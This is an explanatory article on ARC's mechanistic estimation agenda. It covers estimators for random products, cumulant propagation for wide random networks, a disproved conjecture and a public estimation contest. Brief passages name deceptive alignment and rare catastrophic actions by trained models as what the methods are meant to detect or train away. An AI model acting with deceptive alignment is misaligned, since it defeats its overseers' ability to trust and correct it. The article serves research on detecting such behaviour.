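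G does not have to check that π is true. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. Expl can detect this, but there is no short way to demonstrate it, so G has to rely on π without verifying it. Requiring G to verify π would mean multiplying its allowed time by the length of θ, which Neyman doubted would be practical. But trusting π again makes it less clear what counts as structure and what counts as the answer, because π is allowed to report an odd result if the selection of θ produced it, but not if it arose by accident.

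In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher, apparently Christiano, described how the principle had changed ARC's idea of an estimator. ARC used to imagine a single estimator, G(X | π), but now imagines a family, Gₘ(X | π), where m is the computing budget. The structure goes into π, and Gₘ handles the endless unstructured details with more computing time. A question that takes n bits to specify may also need about n bits of extra advice.

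According to the same comment, this removed a problem. In 2025 ARC was prepared to accept some logical facts without explanation, as brute regularities, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. That was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might then count as a brute regularity too. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it wants to deduce that a model is 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than it could by playing out games. The commenter admitted that this made the agenda look a lot more ambitious, but preferred it because ARC would find out sooner whether it was wrong.

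### What "mechanistic" means

The principle is distinctive only because it requires G to be mechanistic. Without that requirement, ordinary sampling would meet the other two on average without explaining anything. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

Neyman gives the example of an estimator that has only a weak argument, which suggests that a network's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs cover only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and the estimator has no argument that the others are similar. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and G may return 1 only once it has that explanation.

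According to Winer's overview, ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule applies "for any object", including parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. The same applies to a correlation found among 100 samples drawn from a deduced statistical model of an early layer.

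Winer's rule deals with ARC's problem from 2022, that a ban on randomness would not exclude sampling. The rule bans generalising without a reason from the parts of a computation that an estimator has examined, whatever the source of the inputs. The estimator may even choose those parts at random.

Winer also associates the word with breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't interact in hidden, harmful ways. A single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, but studying neurons one at a time would miss deception that depends on how they interact. The pieces therefore need to be simple and independent of one another. Many of ARC's algorithms add up terms that would look uncorrelated to a clever gambler with limited computing power.

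Hilton said in his talk that ARC's researchers could confidently classify most methods and had very few edge cases left. That may be enough to guide a small team, but other people can't apply the standard themselves. To refute the principle, a critic would also have to show that no mechanistic estimator exists, which is very hard without knowing exactly what counts as one.

### Counting prime factors

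Winer illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(6) = +1 because 6 = 2 × 3, and λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate S, the average of λ(i) for i from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), after calculating λ for only m of these numbers.

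Sampling adds up the m values and divides by m. The mechanistic estimator adds up the same m values but divides by 2³⁰, which amounts to assuming that the unchecked values average zero. Suppose m is one million and the checked values add up to −1,000. Sampling then gives −0.001, and the mechanistic estimate is about −0.0000009. Each −1 lowers the mechanistic estimate by 1/2³⁰. (Winer's text gives half that amount, which doesn't fit the formula that follows it.)

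If the values behaved like fair coin flips, S would typically be about 0.00003 away from zero. The mechanistic estimate would be off by about that much, and sampling by about 0.001. Almost all of this advantage comes from the initial guess of zero rather than the million calculations. A bad guess would matter just as much: if λ were always +1, sampling would correctly give 1, while the mechanistic estimate would be 0.0009. ARC's answer is that such a regular pattern would have an explanation, which someone could supply as π.

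Winer's estimate assumes that λ averages about zero and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. Winer says in a footnote that the second was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

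For Winer's estimator, the Riemann hypothesis would give strong cancellation in the sum, but not independence. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, for every δ above zero, the absolute value of the sum of λ(i) for i up to N is at most a constant times N^(1/2 + δ). If it is true, the positive and negative values cancel almost as well as coin flips, whose sum is typically about √N in size. But the values still depend on one another. Since λ(ab) always equals λ(a) × λ(b), anyone who knows λ(2) and λ(3) also knows λ(6). The Riemann hypothesis is not even known to imply that neighbouring values, λ(i) and λ(i + 1), are uncorrelated in the long run, which is a case of Chowla's conjecture.

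Cancellation is enough for Winer's estimator if someone checks the numbers from 1 to m. The error is then the sum of the unchecked values divided by 2³⁰. That sum is the difference between two totals, and the N^(1/2 + δ) bound limits how fast both can grow, though it gives no specific figure at 2³⁰. The lack of independence matters if someone chooses the numbers differently. For example, every prime has λ = −1, and there are about 54 million primes below 2³⁰, so checking only the primes would pull the estimate down to about −0.05. That is more than a thousand times further from zero than S would typically be if the values were coin flips.

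### Random half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved under the new target was to estimate what share of all directions x in n-dimensional space lies in k random half-spaces at once. Each of k random directions, v₁ to vₖ, defines a half-space made up of the points x on its side of a plane through the origin, where the dot product v·x is at least zero. This share is also the probability that every neuron in a random one-layer network is active.

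Each half-space contains half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ. The true answer depends on the angles between the vectors. Two vectors at right angles give 1/4, but two vectors 60 degrees apart give 1/3 because their half-spaces overlap more.

ARC's method handles the half-spaces one at a time. Let hᵢ(x) be 1 if x is in the i-th half-space and 0 otherwise. The product of all k functions is 1 exactly when x is in every half-space, so its average is the answer. Calculating the product exactly takes too much computation as k grows, so the method approximates it in steps. It starts with the constant 1, multiplies it by h₁, and replaces the result with the polynomial of some low degree d that approximates it with the smallest mean squared error. It then multiplies that polynomial by h₂, approximates the result in the same way, and continues until it has used every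 half-space. The average of the last polynomial is the estimate.

In the example with two vectors, higher-degree polynomials bring the estimate closer to the exact value of 1/3 at 60 degrees. The coordinates of x can be treated as independent and normally distributed, because only the direction of x affects the answer. With d = 0, the only allowed approximation to h₁ is the constant 1/2, and the final estimate is 1/4, the same as under independence. With d = 1, the best approximation to h₁ is 0.5 + 0.399(v₁·x), which replaces the sudden jump with a sloping line. Multiplying this by h₂ and taking the average gives 1/4 plus the cosine of the angle between the vectors divided by 6.28. At 60 degrees that is 0.330, and allowing cubic terms raises it to 0.3329.

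To compete with sampling, ARC takes d to be the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². A polynomial of degree d in n variables has roughly nᵈ coefficients, so the estimator tracks at most about as many coefficients as sampling would use inputs. For example, if n is 100 and sampling would use 10,000 inputs, d is 2.

Finding the best polynomial quickly was the hard part. Ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, or 100 million steps in a case where sampling needs 10,000 runs. ARC reduced this to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family whose members are uncorrelated when x is normally distributed.

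Hilton said in his talk that ARC had proved that the method's error shrinks at least as fast as sampling's as the budget grows, and that experimental results were consistent with this. But the experiments compared one sample with one term of a polynomial, and a term takes more compute. They therefore showed that the method should eventually overtake sampling, not that it already needed less compute. ARC also had no general solution for directions that are more likely to point some ways than others, or for directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

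### Other random products

Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, extended the method to any problem of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)

where F is a simple function, the context c consists of k random pieces, and the task is to average over x. For half-spaces, cᵢ is a direction, and F is 1 if x lies on the right side of the plane.

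The approach alternates between a deduction step, which multiplies in one more factor exactly, and a projection step, which simplifies the result before it becomes unmanageable. Gabriel Wu (2025) named such methods deduction–projection estimators after these two steps, in the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. ARC's method for random MLPs alternates in the same way.

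The difficulty is deciding what to discard. After i factors, the estimator has a function g(x), which it will later multiply by f(x), the product of the remaining factors. It only has to preserve the features of g that affect the average of f(x)g(x). Computing f exactly would require doing the rest of the calculation, but ARC knows the distribution that f comes from, so it can calculate the average of f(x)f(y) over that distribution for any two inputs x and y. These averages form a kernel. The kernel's eigenfunctions are basic patterns that can be combined to build any function, and each pattern's eigenvalue measures how strongly it tends to appear in f. The projection step keeps the part of g made from the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and the largest discarded eigenvalue bounds the error. For half-spaces, it keeps the low-degree polynomials.

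ARC applied this to a standard logic problem, estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfy a 3-CNF formula. Such a formula joins many clauses with AND, and each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with OR. A clause such as "a or b or c" fails for only one of the eight settings of its variables, so treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)ᵏ for k clauses. For two clauses, that is 0.766. But "a or b or c" and "a or d or e" tend to be satisfied together because both contain "a", and the true fraction is 0.781. If the second clause contains "not a" instead, the two can never both fail, and the fraction is 0.75. The estimator has to include many small corrections like these. ARC also has a second algorithm for the problem, by Winer, which simulates random walks.

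Permanents also fit the form. Let x be a way of choosing one entry from each row and column of an n × n matrix, and let the k = n factors be the chosen entries. The average over x is the permanent divided by n!, the number of possible choices. In November 2025 ARC listed permanents of random matrices with entries of 1 or −1 among its solved problems, and by May 2026 it described that case as trivial. If two choices differ, each includes entries that the other lacks, so their products are uncorrelated. A mechanistic estimator can therefore calculate m of the products, add them up and divide by n! instead of m, as in Winer's example with prime factors, though here the lack of correlation is a theorem.

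Matrices with random entries of 0 or 1 are harder, because products that share entries are more likely to both be 1. In a 3 × 3 matrix, the products of two choices that share one entry are both 1 with probability 1/32, twice the probability if they were independent.

| Problem | Random pieces, c | Averaged over, x | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | k directions | Directions | Roughly as good or better, up to logarithmic factors |
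| 3-CNF formulas | k clauses | True-or-false assignments | Roughly as good or better, up to logarithmic factors |
| Permanents, entries 1 or −1 | Rows of the matrix | Choices of one entry per row and column | Trivial to match |
| Permanents, entries 0 or 1 | Rows of the matrix | Choices of one entry per row and column | Further behind |

According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the approach generally works where the problem is symmetric enough for ARC to find the patterns and calculate with them quickly. Trained networks don't have such symmetry. The results are good evidence that deduction can compete with sampling on random objects. But these problems have no θ, so they need no explanation π and don't test the part of the principle that concerns explanations.

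### The stronger conjecture

In 2026 ARC spent about six months on a conjecture that would have let it avoid defining "mechanistic". On 4 December, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported that the conjecture was almost certainly false.

ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, if only slightly. After m samples, sampling's expected squared error is V/m. Adding up these errors for every budget m = 1, 2, 3, … gives V × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, though very slowly. ARC calls this total the cumulative squared error, and the conjecture is that a mechanistic estimator could always keep it finite. To do so, the estimator's squared error must shrink faster than 1/m by roughly a logarithmic factor.

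A list of 2³⁰ coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, shows the difference. For an estimator that starts from zero and divides by 2³⁰, the squared errors for all budgets up to the full list add up to about 0.5, and the total would be about the same for a far longer list. For sampling, the total over the same budgets is about 21 and grows with the length of the list.

ARC found estimators with a finite total for several kinds of problem. One estimates the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random CNF formula. Another estimates the result of contracting random tensors, which means multiplying arrays of numbers and summing over their shared indices, as in matrix multiplication. A third estimates the covariance of the output after several linear operations applied in sequence, and it works even for the worst choice of operations.

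If the conjecture had been true in general, ARC might have been able to find mechanistic estimators by searching for any estimator with a finite total. That is a formal property, which is much easier for AI systems to work with than an informal idea. Just as ARC was about to release its paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture, in a direct collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. Christiano is on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. ARC checked the counterexample in Lean and announced it alongside the paper, which it released in roughly its original form.

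ARC has not written a full account of the counterexample. It published a short summary generated by another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, which could easily reproduce a counterexample from the summary. In the counterexample, each input follows a path through a long series of random maps, and stored segments of other paths serve as shortcuts. ARC's researchers studied the counterexample closely enough to conclude that it is a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording.

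The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts only how many values of a random function an estimator looks up. ARC's main conjecture was about computing time, and refuting it may require also assuming that certain calculations are hard. ARC nevertheless considers the main conjecture very likely false. The estimators for particular problems still work.

The result also doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which never required an estimator to beat sampling. ARC describes the result as only a small negative update on the principle and on ARC's agenda. That seems fair mathematically, but ARC has lost its best prospect of replacing "mechanistic" with something others could check. It has also lost some confidence in splitting a quantity into independent contributions as a general method for building estimators.

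The proxy had a flaw even before the counterexample. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs more evenly than random sampling does, often have a finite total too, but they still rely on the assumption that unseen inputs resemble the tested ones. Wu and colleagues had found that one such method reduced error by a factor of 1 to 10 compared with ordinary sampling on random networks. Beating sampling is therefore not always possible, and it doesn't prove that a method is mechanistic, though ARC still sometimes finds it a useful goal to give to AI systems.

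The work took about a person-year, and ARC called it a strategic mistake, even given what it knew at the start. ARC could have foreseen that AI systems might well soon settle such a formal question, and it thinks its researchers should have spent less time on it. Since then, ARC has put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

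## Estimating the output of random networks without running them

ARC's half-space estimator handles the equivalent of one random layer. In May 2026 ARC published a method by Wu and colleagues for random networks with several layers. It estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. On wide networks, it needs far less computation than sampling.

### The problem

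A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network that alternates two operations. First, a weight matrix gives each neuron a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Then a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, acts on each neuron separately. The main choice here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With L hidden layers, weight matrices W₁ to W₍L+1₎ and activation function φ, the network computes

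M(x) = W₍L+1₎ φ(W₍L₎ … φ(W₂ φ(W₁x)) …)

Every layer has the same width, n. The n inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are also random, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training.

The estimator takes one network's weights and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. Most theory about wide random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the weights. That wouldn't help here because the final-layer weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over all possible networks is zero for every input, even though a single network's average output usually isn't zero. Wu and colleagues average over networks only when they measure the estimator's typical squared error.

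Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a tolerance of ε. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer for a network of width n, so the total time grows as n²/ε². At width 256 and a tolerance of 0.01, sampling takes about 655 million multiplications per layer.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron's weights are (3, 4), so it receives 3x₁ + 4x₂. This sum is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. After ReLU, a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π), so the first neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.995.

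The second neuron's weights are (1, 0), so it depends only on x₁ and its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If the output weights are (1, −2), the network's average output is 1.995 − 2 × 0.399, or about 1.197. This calculation is exact even though the two neurons are correlated through x₁, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.025.

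The same calculation works for any network with one hidden layer, but not for a network with two. Suppose the output above passes through another ReLU, making it a neuron in a second hidden layer. Before this ReLU, its value has a mean of 1.197 and a standard deviation of about 2.508. If it were Gaussian, its average after the ReLU would be about 1.711. The true average, which can be worked out exactly in such a small case, is about 1.421.

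The Gaussian assumption fails because the first layer's ReLUs change the shape of the distribution. For about 35% of inputs, both first-layer neurons output 0, so the second-layer neuron receives exactly 0, which practically never happens with a Gaussian variable. The mean and variance of that neuron's input no longer determine its average output after the ReLU, so an estimator needs to carry more information about the distribution from layer to layer.

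### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

Wu and colleagues represent this information as cumulants, which are summary statistics of a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The third-order cumulant measures how lopsided a single neuron's values are or, for three different neurons, a three-way relationship that their covariances don't capture.

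In the two-neuron example, correcting for the third-order cumulant lowers the estimate from 1.711 to about 1.607, which removes about a third of the error. Such a narrow network is a hard case for this approach. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related terms, so its value before the ReLU is close to Gaussian and a few corrections remove a much larger share of the error.

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some maximum order K. For the inputs, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0. With K = 2, it then goes through the network as follows:

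1. **Weight matrix.** Multiply the vector of means by W, and replace the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. If the means and covariances going in are right, so are those coming out.
2. **Each neuron after ReLU.** Treat the neuron's value as Gaussian, and calculate the average of ReLU(z) and of ReLU(z)². The first is the neuron's new mean. The second minus the square of the first is its new variance.
3. **Each pair of different neurons after ReLU.** Multiply their covariance by the probability that the first neuron is active and by the probability that the second is.
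4. **Next layer.** Repeat until the last weight matrix, then return the means.

In the example, the first weight matrix gives the two neurons variances of 25 and 1 and a covariance of 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Each neuron is active half the time, so the estimated covariance after ReLU is 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75, compared with a true value of 0.898.

The third step uses only the first term of an infinite series. The series comes from writing ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which ARC also used for half-spaces. Here the polynomials are fitted to each neuron's mean and variance. The next term in the series would add 0.143 and bring the covariance to 0.893. For higher orders, Wu and colleagues use a more general formula that sums contributions from diagrams, each representing one way for the cumulants before the ReLU to link the neurons in question.

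Including higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but involves many more numbers. At width 256 there are 256 means and 65,536 entries in the covariance matrix, but about 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, though many are duplicates by symmetry. The algorithm leaves out cumulants above order K, which is a form of the presumption of independence because it assumes neurons have no relationships more complicated than the ones it tracks.

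### Why a neuron paired with itself needs special treatment

The second step above handles variances separately from covariances. Without this, the method would fail.

For two ReLU neurons whose inputs have mean 0 and correlation ρ, the second term of the series for their covariance is ρ/π times the first. In a wide random network of width n, different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. Dropping the second term at that width changes their covariance by about 2%, and the change is smaller in wider networks.

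But a variance is a neuron's covariance with itself, so ρ is 1. For the second neuron in the example, the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 after ReLU, more than a quarter below the true value of 0.341, and widening the network does not reduce this error. Higher-order cumulants have the same problem whenever a neuron appears in them more than once.

Wu and colleagues therefore expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, and call the resulting quantities power cumulants. For variances, this amounts to the calculation in the second step. The example's second neuron has an average squared output of 1/2, and the square of its average output is 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Subtracting the second from the first gives the correct variance of 0.341.

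When K is odd, the algorithm makes a further correction by tracking a single number that summarises the repeated-neuron cumulants of the next order up. With K = 1, for instance, this number is the layer's total variance, which the algorithm treats as evenly shared among the neurons. Without it, the algorithm would track only means and have no measure of how widely each neuron's values spread.

When Wu and colleagues removed both corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. Hilton writes in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that ARC found these details only because it had reorganised its research around outperforming sampling. This is good evidence that the 2025 change of target was productive, since ARC had proposed cumulant propagation in 2022 but had not found these corrections.

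Other researchers had developed parts of the method. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for a single neuron's mean and variance in 1999. Kirsten Fischer and others described cumulant propagation for MLPs in 2022 and used the covariance version to train small networks, including on images of handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues extended it to any order and analysed its errors on wide random networks.

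### The two theorems

Both theorems assume polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of hidden layers as the width n grows. The tolerance ε may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The squared error is an average over random weights.

- **First theorem:** some estimator has a squared error of at most a constant times ε² and takes time of at most a constant times n²/ε². This matches sampling.
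- **Second theorem:** if ε² is also at most a constant times 1/n², the time can be cut to a constant times n/ε². This is n times faster than sampling.

The extra factor of n comes from storing the cumulants more compactly. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/nᴷ. The basic algorithm takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹, most of it spent multiplying the largest table of cumulants by the weights. From the third order up, however, that table can be written in terms of smaller tables and kept in that form throughout the network. This reduces the time to about nᴷ without changing the estimates.

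For example, a tolerance a little stricter than ε² = 1/n² requires K = 3, so the compact version takes about n³ steps. Sampling needs about n² runs of n² steps each, or n⁴ in total. At width 256, ignoring constants, the compact version takes about 17 million steps and sampling takes about 4.3 billion.

ReLU is not a polynomial, so neither theorem strictly covers the networks in most of the experiments. Wu and colleagues believe that with more work they could extend the proofs to ReLU and most other activation functions. The theorems also give no guarantee for any particular width, because they leave out constants that could be large. These constants depend on the number of layers, and the method gets worse as networks get deeper.

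### How it performed

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order. For each combination, they used five sets of random weights. They found the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs, far more computation than any of the estimates used.

On networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With 8, the method fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Results were similar for two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh.

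On wide networks, the error shrank with width at close to the predicted rate, which suggests that the theory describes ReLU well enough. The method did badly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, and tracking more cumulants there sometimes made its estimates worse.

Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, and their experiments roughly fit this when L is large. With K = 3, doubling the layers would make the squared error eight times larger, while the error of sampling would stay the same. The compact version's running time also grows with the square of the depth, while sampling time grows linearly. Wu and colleagues believe that a method without sampling could avoid the growth in error, but they don't have one. They also don't know how to match sampling when the width is fixed and the required accuracy increases.

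All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. In practice the method is often slower than sampling, because some steps that account for few of its operations take up most of its running time. Wu and colleagues also left out of their count some duplicate calculations that their code performs but a better program would skip. ARC made no serious attempt to speed up the code, so the slow running times may be fixable, but for now the reported efficiency gains are mostly theoretical.

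### Rare outputs

The advantage over sampling was larger for rare events, which matter more to ARC than averages do. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The networks were 256 wide, with three ordinary hidden layers before the threshold.

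Cumulant propagation had a computation budget equal to about 5,695 sampling runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. It remained more accurate than sampling and three other simple methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the 1 in 5,700 threshold.

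This is the best evidence so far for ARC's hope that reasoning from weights will be most useful where sampling fails. In ARC's 2024 experiments on small language models, importance sampling beat ARC's methods, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The language models were trained, and their rare outputs could depend on particular combinations of words. Here the weights are random, and the rare event is a nearly Gaussian quantity crossing a threshold. A catastrophic action by a trained model would probably be more like the language models' rare outputs.

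### Training a network on the estimates

Cumulant propagation produces a formula that can be differentiated, so developers could calculate how a small change to each weight would change the estimate, and use this to train a network. ARC calls this mechanistic training. Like ARC's plan for adversarial training, it could in principle make a rare dangerous event less likely without producing an example of it. ARC hopes this would eventually prevent deceptive alignment, because a model would no longer be judged only on its behaviour during training.

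Wu and colleagues tried a small version, which they call mechanistic distillation. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Both of their networks had 4 hidden layers. The teacher had random weights and a width of 16, and the student had a width of 8. Ordinary distillation would run both networks on random inputs and adjust the student to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Mechanistic distillation uses the two networks' weights to estimate the average difference between their outputs, then adjusts the student to reduce that estimate.

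The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used a similar amount of computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the student's weights stop being random as it learns, so the method's guarantees no longer apply. The networks were also very narrow, and the method is weakest on narrow networks. The experiment shows that training on such estimates is possible, but gives no practical reason to do so yet. ARC would still have to extend the method to trained networks.

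### A public contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) knew that its method broke down on deep networks and was very confident that others could improve it. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it invited outsiders to try. The contest, which ARC ran with AIcrowd, opened in late May 2026.

Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of every neuron. To calculate the public scores, AIcrowd ran each program on a fixed set of these networks and compared its estimates for the final layer with averages from a very large number of samples. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. ARC said it ultimately wanted whichever method worked best, but it strongly expected the best possible method to use no sampling.

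The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, so lower was better. The multiplier had a minimum, so that an inaccurate program couldn't win by doing very little computation. If a program went over budget on a network, AIcrowd replaced its estimates for that network with zeros. The budget was a number of arithmetic operations, counted by a special software library, so that fast hardware wouldn't give anyone an advantage.

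| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width | Budget in operations | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

The computing budget in each round was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the sampling used to produce the reference answers took about 15,000 times as much computation, which implies roughly a billion runs per network.

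Most of the prize money was for the best scores, with $25,000 for first place in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2. ARC also set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic contribution. This prize goes to the method that ARC thinks most improves its understanding of the problem, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. ARC was less interested in methods that relied heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by AI.

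ARC encouraged entrants to use AI as much as they liked. It wanted to see how far language models could get on a research problem with a clear numerical score, though it wasn't sure it would learn anything general from what they wrote.

### Phase 1: sampling did better

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The conjecture about depth would predict this, because Phase 1 had the highest ratio of layers to width of any round, at 1/8. With K = 3, (L/n)ᴷ is 1/512, compared with 1/262,144 for the network with 4 hidden layers in ARC's paper.

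Entrants found ways to make sampling much more efficient. Doubling the input to a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, so a program can account exactly for the input's length and sample only its direction. It can also replace random directions with a fixed set spread very evenly. skye_nygaard (2026) used such a set and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's reference figure for plain sampling.

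The entry described in *My Approach Write-Up for the submission 327651* combined a fixed design with some analysis of the network. It first ran a few samples to sort the neurons into three groups. It dropped the neurons that were almost always off. Those that were almost always on behaved like plain multiplication, so in the later layers the program could fold them into a single linear calculation. Only the remaining, uncertain neurons needed full sampling.

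jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published write-ups, describes another mixture, by a group called Team Puffi. It sampled along fixed directions but also used a form of cumulant propagation through the first nine layers. Where the two disagreed at the ninth layer, the program used the difference to correct the final result, which lowered the error by 17.6%. Team Puffi also entered a program that didn't sample at all, and its score was about 18 times worse.

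| Phase 1 entry | Approach | Public score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, main entry | Sampling corrected by analysis | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 times better |
| Submission 327651 | Sampling guided by analysis | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 times better |
| skye_nygaard | Sampling with a fixed design | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 times better |
| Submission 314695 | Analysis | 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 times worse |
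| Team Puffi, second entry | Analysis | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times worse |

Submission 314695, described in *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, used little of its budget, so its adjusted score makes it look more accurate than it was. Before the adjustment, its error was about nine times that of plain sampling.

Sampling along fixed directions may be close to its limit. The survey reports that one entrant, kaileh57, used 66,048 fixed directions and proved that no other fixed set of that size could do more than about 0.02% better, assuming an idealised, infinitely wide network and no negative weights on the samples. Further gains would have to come from using less compute per run or from adapting to the particular network, as the mixtures did.

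The entries in the table may not be the best, because many of the leaders published nothing. Two scores at the top of the public board were too good for any published method to explain, and they disappeared in a final rescore. Public scores can be misleading because entrants could fit their programs to the networks used for scoring. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that it ran every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks, partly to catch such differences.

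### Phase 2: reasoning from weights did better

ARC and AIcrowd changed the network for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. They made it four times as wide and half as deep, which lowered the ratio of layers to width to 1/64, the same as in the paper's experiments with width 256 and 4 hidden layers, where ARC's method had done well.

In *Everything we tried*, the entrant 504aldo published a program based on third-order cumulant propagation that ranked about tenth on the public board in September. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. By 504aldo's measurements, pure sampling would have scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, some 200 times worse. Even the simple covariance version that ARC gave every entrant scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, about three times better than sampling.

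ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so 504aldo first had to make it more efficient. The program stores third-order cumulants as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier layer where a ReLU created them. 504aldo rearranged the algebra so that handling each contribution took four large matrix multiplications instead of about seven, without changing the result. The program then compresses the older contributions, which lose detail as they pass through more layers. It can't discard them, because leaving out even one made the final error about four times larger.

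The biggest later gain in accuracy came from fourth-order cumulants, which took too much computation to track in full. 504aldo found that an important part of them was roughly a multiple of the covariances, with a different multiplier for each layer. Adding this approximation halved the score with almost no extra computation, though nobody has explained why it works.

The 16 multipliers came from fitting eight public networks, so the program relies on new networks resembling those eight. That part isn't mechanistic by ARC's working rule. But an earlier version without the multipliers scored 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, more than 50 times better than sampling, so most of the advantage came from reasoning about the weights.

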